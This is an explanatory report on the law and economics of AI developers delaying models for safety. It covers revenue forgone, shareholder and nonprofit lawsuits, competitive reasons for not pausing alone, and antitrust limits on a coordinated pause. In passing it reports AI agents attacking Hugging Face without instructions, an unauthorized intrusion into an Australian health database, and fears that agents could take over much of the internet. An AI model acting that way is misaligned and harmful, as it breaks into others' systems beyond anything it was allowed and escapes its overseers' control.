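Anthropic gave up whatever revenue a general release would have earned. If wider sales would have added 10% to its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, the restriction cost about $1.2 billion in that quarter, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the federal government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June. Yet revenue for the quarter was more than double the previous quarter's, which suggests that the company can manage without its best models for a few weeks.

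A profit-minded board might have restricted Mythos Preview too. If criminals had used it to break into a hospital, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and new regulation. The program also introduced the model to large organizations that might later pay for it, and gave Anthropic publicity as a careful company while it prepared to sell shares.

### Other revenue turned down

Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in 2025. Amodei called this "forgoing significant short-term revenue" to avoid strengthening Chinese AI, and in February 2026 he put the loss at several hundred million dollars. The restriction also helps Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Claude's answers.

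Google, part of an ordinary corporation with public shareholders, made a comparable choice in October 2018, when it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, but it also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway. Google's leaders were free both to make a pledge not to build AI for weapons and to drop it, as they did in 2025.

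OpenAI has delayed models at the request of its Safety and Security Committee, and in August 2026 it paused some work on Astra. It has not published what the delays or the pause cost.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes does not. The documented cases support a modest version of Amodei's claim. They show a company accepting losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, but no documented loss is close to the $4 billion cost of the 90-day delay.

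### Suits over too much caution or too little

No shareholder appears to have sued an AI developer for being too careful. The closest case is an antitrust suit by subscribers who object to several companies slowing down together but accept that each company may slow down on its own.

Shareholders do not appear to have sued the leading developers over carelessness or exaggerated safety claims either. The main suit alleging carelessness comes from four nonprofit advocacy groups, which sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court on November 12, 2026. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, who also campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

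Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face incident and then describes others, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. The nonprofits are suing under a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

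To sue under this statute, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property. A future catastrophe does not meet that test, so the nonprofits will need present losses that they can trace to the companies' conduct. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind both ordinary corporations and PBCs, regardless of how their directors had weighed the risks.

Families of people who died after using chatbots have also sued OpenAI. They seek compensation for the deaths and do not need to prove that any director breached a duty to the company.

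Shareholders who claim that a company overstated its safety usually need to have bought shares at an inflated price and lost money when the truth came out. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and Anthropic's have traded only since November 2026. Anthropic also warned buyers about catastrophic risks in its prospectus, which makes it harder to argue that the company hid them.

The lack of suits over excess caution is only weak evidence that the law permits caution. Until 2026, the developers most willing to make sacrifices for safety had no public shareholders. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, other shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and SpaceX requires a 3% stake to bring a derivative suit. The sums were also too small to justify a lawsuit. If Anthropic lost the whole $200 million Pentagon contract, the share of that lost revenue borne by an investor with 1% of the company would be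 at most $2 million.

Shareholders must also know about a decision before they can challenge it, and companies seldom announce that a model is late for safety reasons. A better test of a chief executive's legal freedom would be a public safety delay that cost billions of dollars at a company without a controlling shareholder, such as Microsoft. If nobody sued, or if a court quickly dismissed the suit, there would be practical evidence of that freedom as well as support from legal doctrine.

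### Why leaders say they do not slow down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first on its own, by giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like employees have. The second, common limits on the pace of progress, requires agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly supported the proposals on the same day.

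Other statements from 2026 also help explain why companies that want to slow down keep going.

| Statement | Reason for not slowing alone | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, by June | A lone pause would only change which company leads | Competition |
| Employees of several leading developers, July | Intense competitive pressure | Competition |
| Amodei, September | Common limits need rivals' cooperation and, in part, government support | Competition and government action |
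| Altman, September | None, though a federal framework would be welcome | No obstacle given |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October | Rivals would beat a company that did not automate AI research | Competition |
| Amodei, November | Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first | Competition between countries |

None of the six mentions a duty to shareholders, though five mention competition. The prospectus is the most explicit about money. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, a process that Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down.

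Legal duty may still influence AI chief executives who do not mention it. Amodei and Altman run public benefit corporations, so they could not credibly say that the law makes them put shareholders first. Hassabis works for an ordinary corporation and could make that claim more credibly, but blaming shareholders for a dangerous release would alarm the public and might invite regulation. Musk controls SpaceX and has little reason to fear its shareholders.

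These explanations also leave out funding, although outsiders bring it up. Toner said developers have extremely strong commercial incentives to launch quickly and would put pressure on any test required before release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei called for restraint while Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. On that view, a general slowdown would help preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

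Competition can also increase the cost of caution to shareholders without any change in the law. Suppose that the example company waits 90 days alone. Customers move to rivals, so the delay costs $8 billion, not $4 billion. The rivals' similar models leave three-quarters of the risk in place, and a catastrophe would destroy the company whoever caused it. Waiting then benefits its shareholders only when

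*p* > 8 / (500 × 0.25) = 6.4%.

If every rival waited too, the delay would remove the whole risk and cost the company $4 billion, and the threshold would return to 0.8%. At a risk of 2%, an ordinary corporation's directors would therefore expect shareholders to gain from waiting if every rival also waited, but to lose if the company waited alone. A leader who blames competition for a decision not to wait may be describing the shareholders' interest without mentioning shareholders.

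Companies can also use the argument to excuse each other. If each waits for the rest, no slowdown will come, even if all of them sincerely want one. Amodei's commitment to outside evaluators shows that a company can take some steps alone, though evaluators cost far less than a delayed model. He also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop, whatever its rivals did, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

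### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms, but condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever their purpose. Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually condemn agreements to limit output automatically, and that a joint pause looks much like such an agreement.

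A company that delays a model on its own has made no agreement with a competitor, so section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. The risk grows as companies bind themselves more tightly to one another. Felstead discussed a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses and notifies the others, which then pause work on similar models. The scheme would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with an independent auditor. But notification, verification and penalties for cheating, which make a pause reliable, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

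Safety may be no defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI developers could answer that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought their products, and Felstead thought a court might treat a closely monitored pause more leniently, though no company could count on that.

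On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the essay and the other leaders' replies formed an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The companies had not commented when the Associated Press reported the suit the next day.

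The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and public support for a proposal is not a promise to carry it out. Amodei described coordination as a future step that would need government help. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found private commitments, or if the companies delayed similar models at the same time without separate reasons. They must also prove that a slowdown harmed subscribers.

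Successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses. Suppose four companies agree to the 90-day delay, and 100 million subscribers prove that it made their subscriptions worth $1 a month less. Their losses over the three months are $300 million, so the companies owe $900 million, and the plaintiffs can collect all of it from any one of them.

Directors who knowingly made an illegal agreement would also breach their duty of loyalty under the principle in *Massey*. A board could therefore lawfully order a delay on its own but breach its duties by agreeing to the same delay with a rival.

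Some people want antitrust law to let AI companies discuss safety while still prohibiting ordinary collusion. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic limited a joint safety evaluation to models they had already released, and the International Center for Law & Economics suggested that antitrust concerns might explain why. If so, legal uncertainty discourages cooperation that a court might have allowed.

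Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin work on safety assurances, which gave critics some support.

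Many antitrust specialists take a position between the two. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most contributors opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as a Justice Department letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. One contributor warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Guidance would help less than it seems, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on collaboration between competitors.

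Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a statute requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The statute would also bind rivals, which removes the main reason leaders give for not waiting. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with speed limits on self-improving AI, and says that compliance should not protect companies from liability for the harm they cause.
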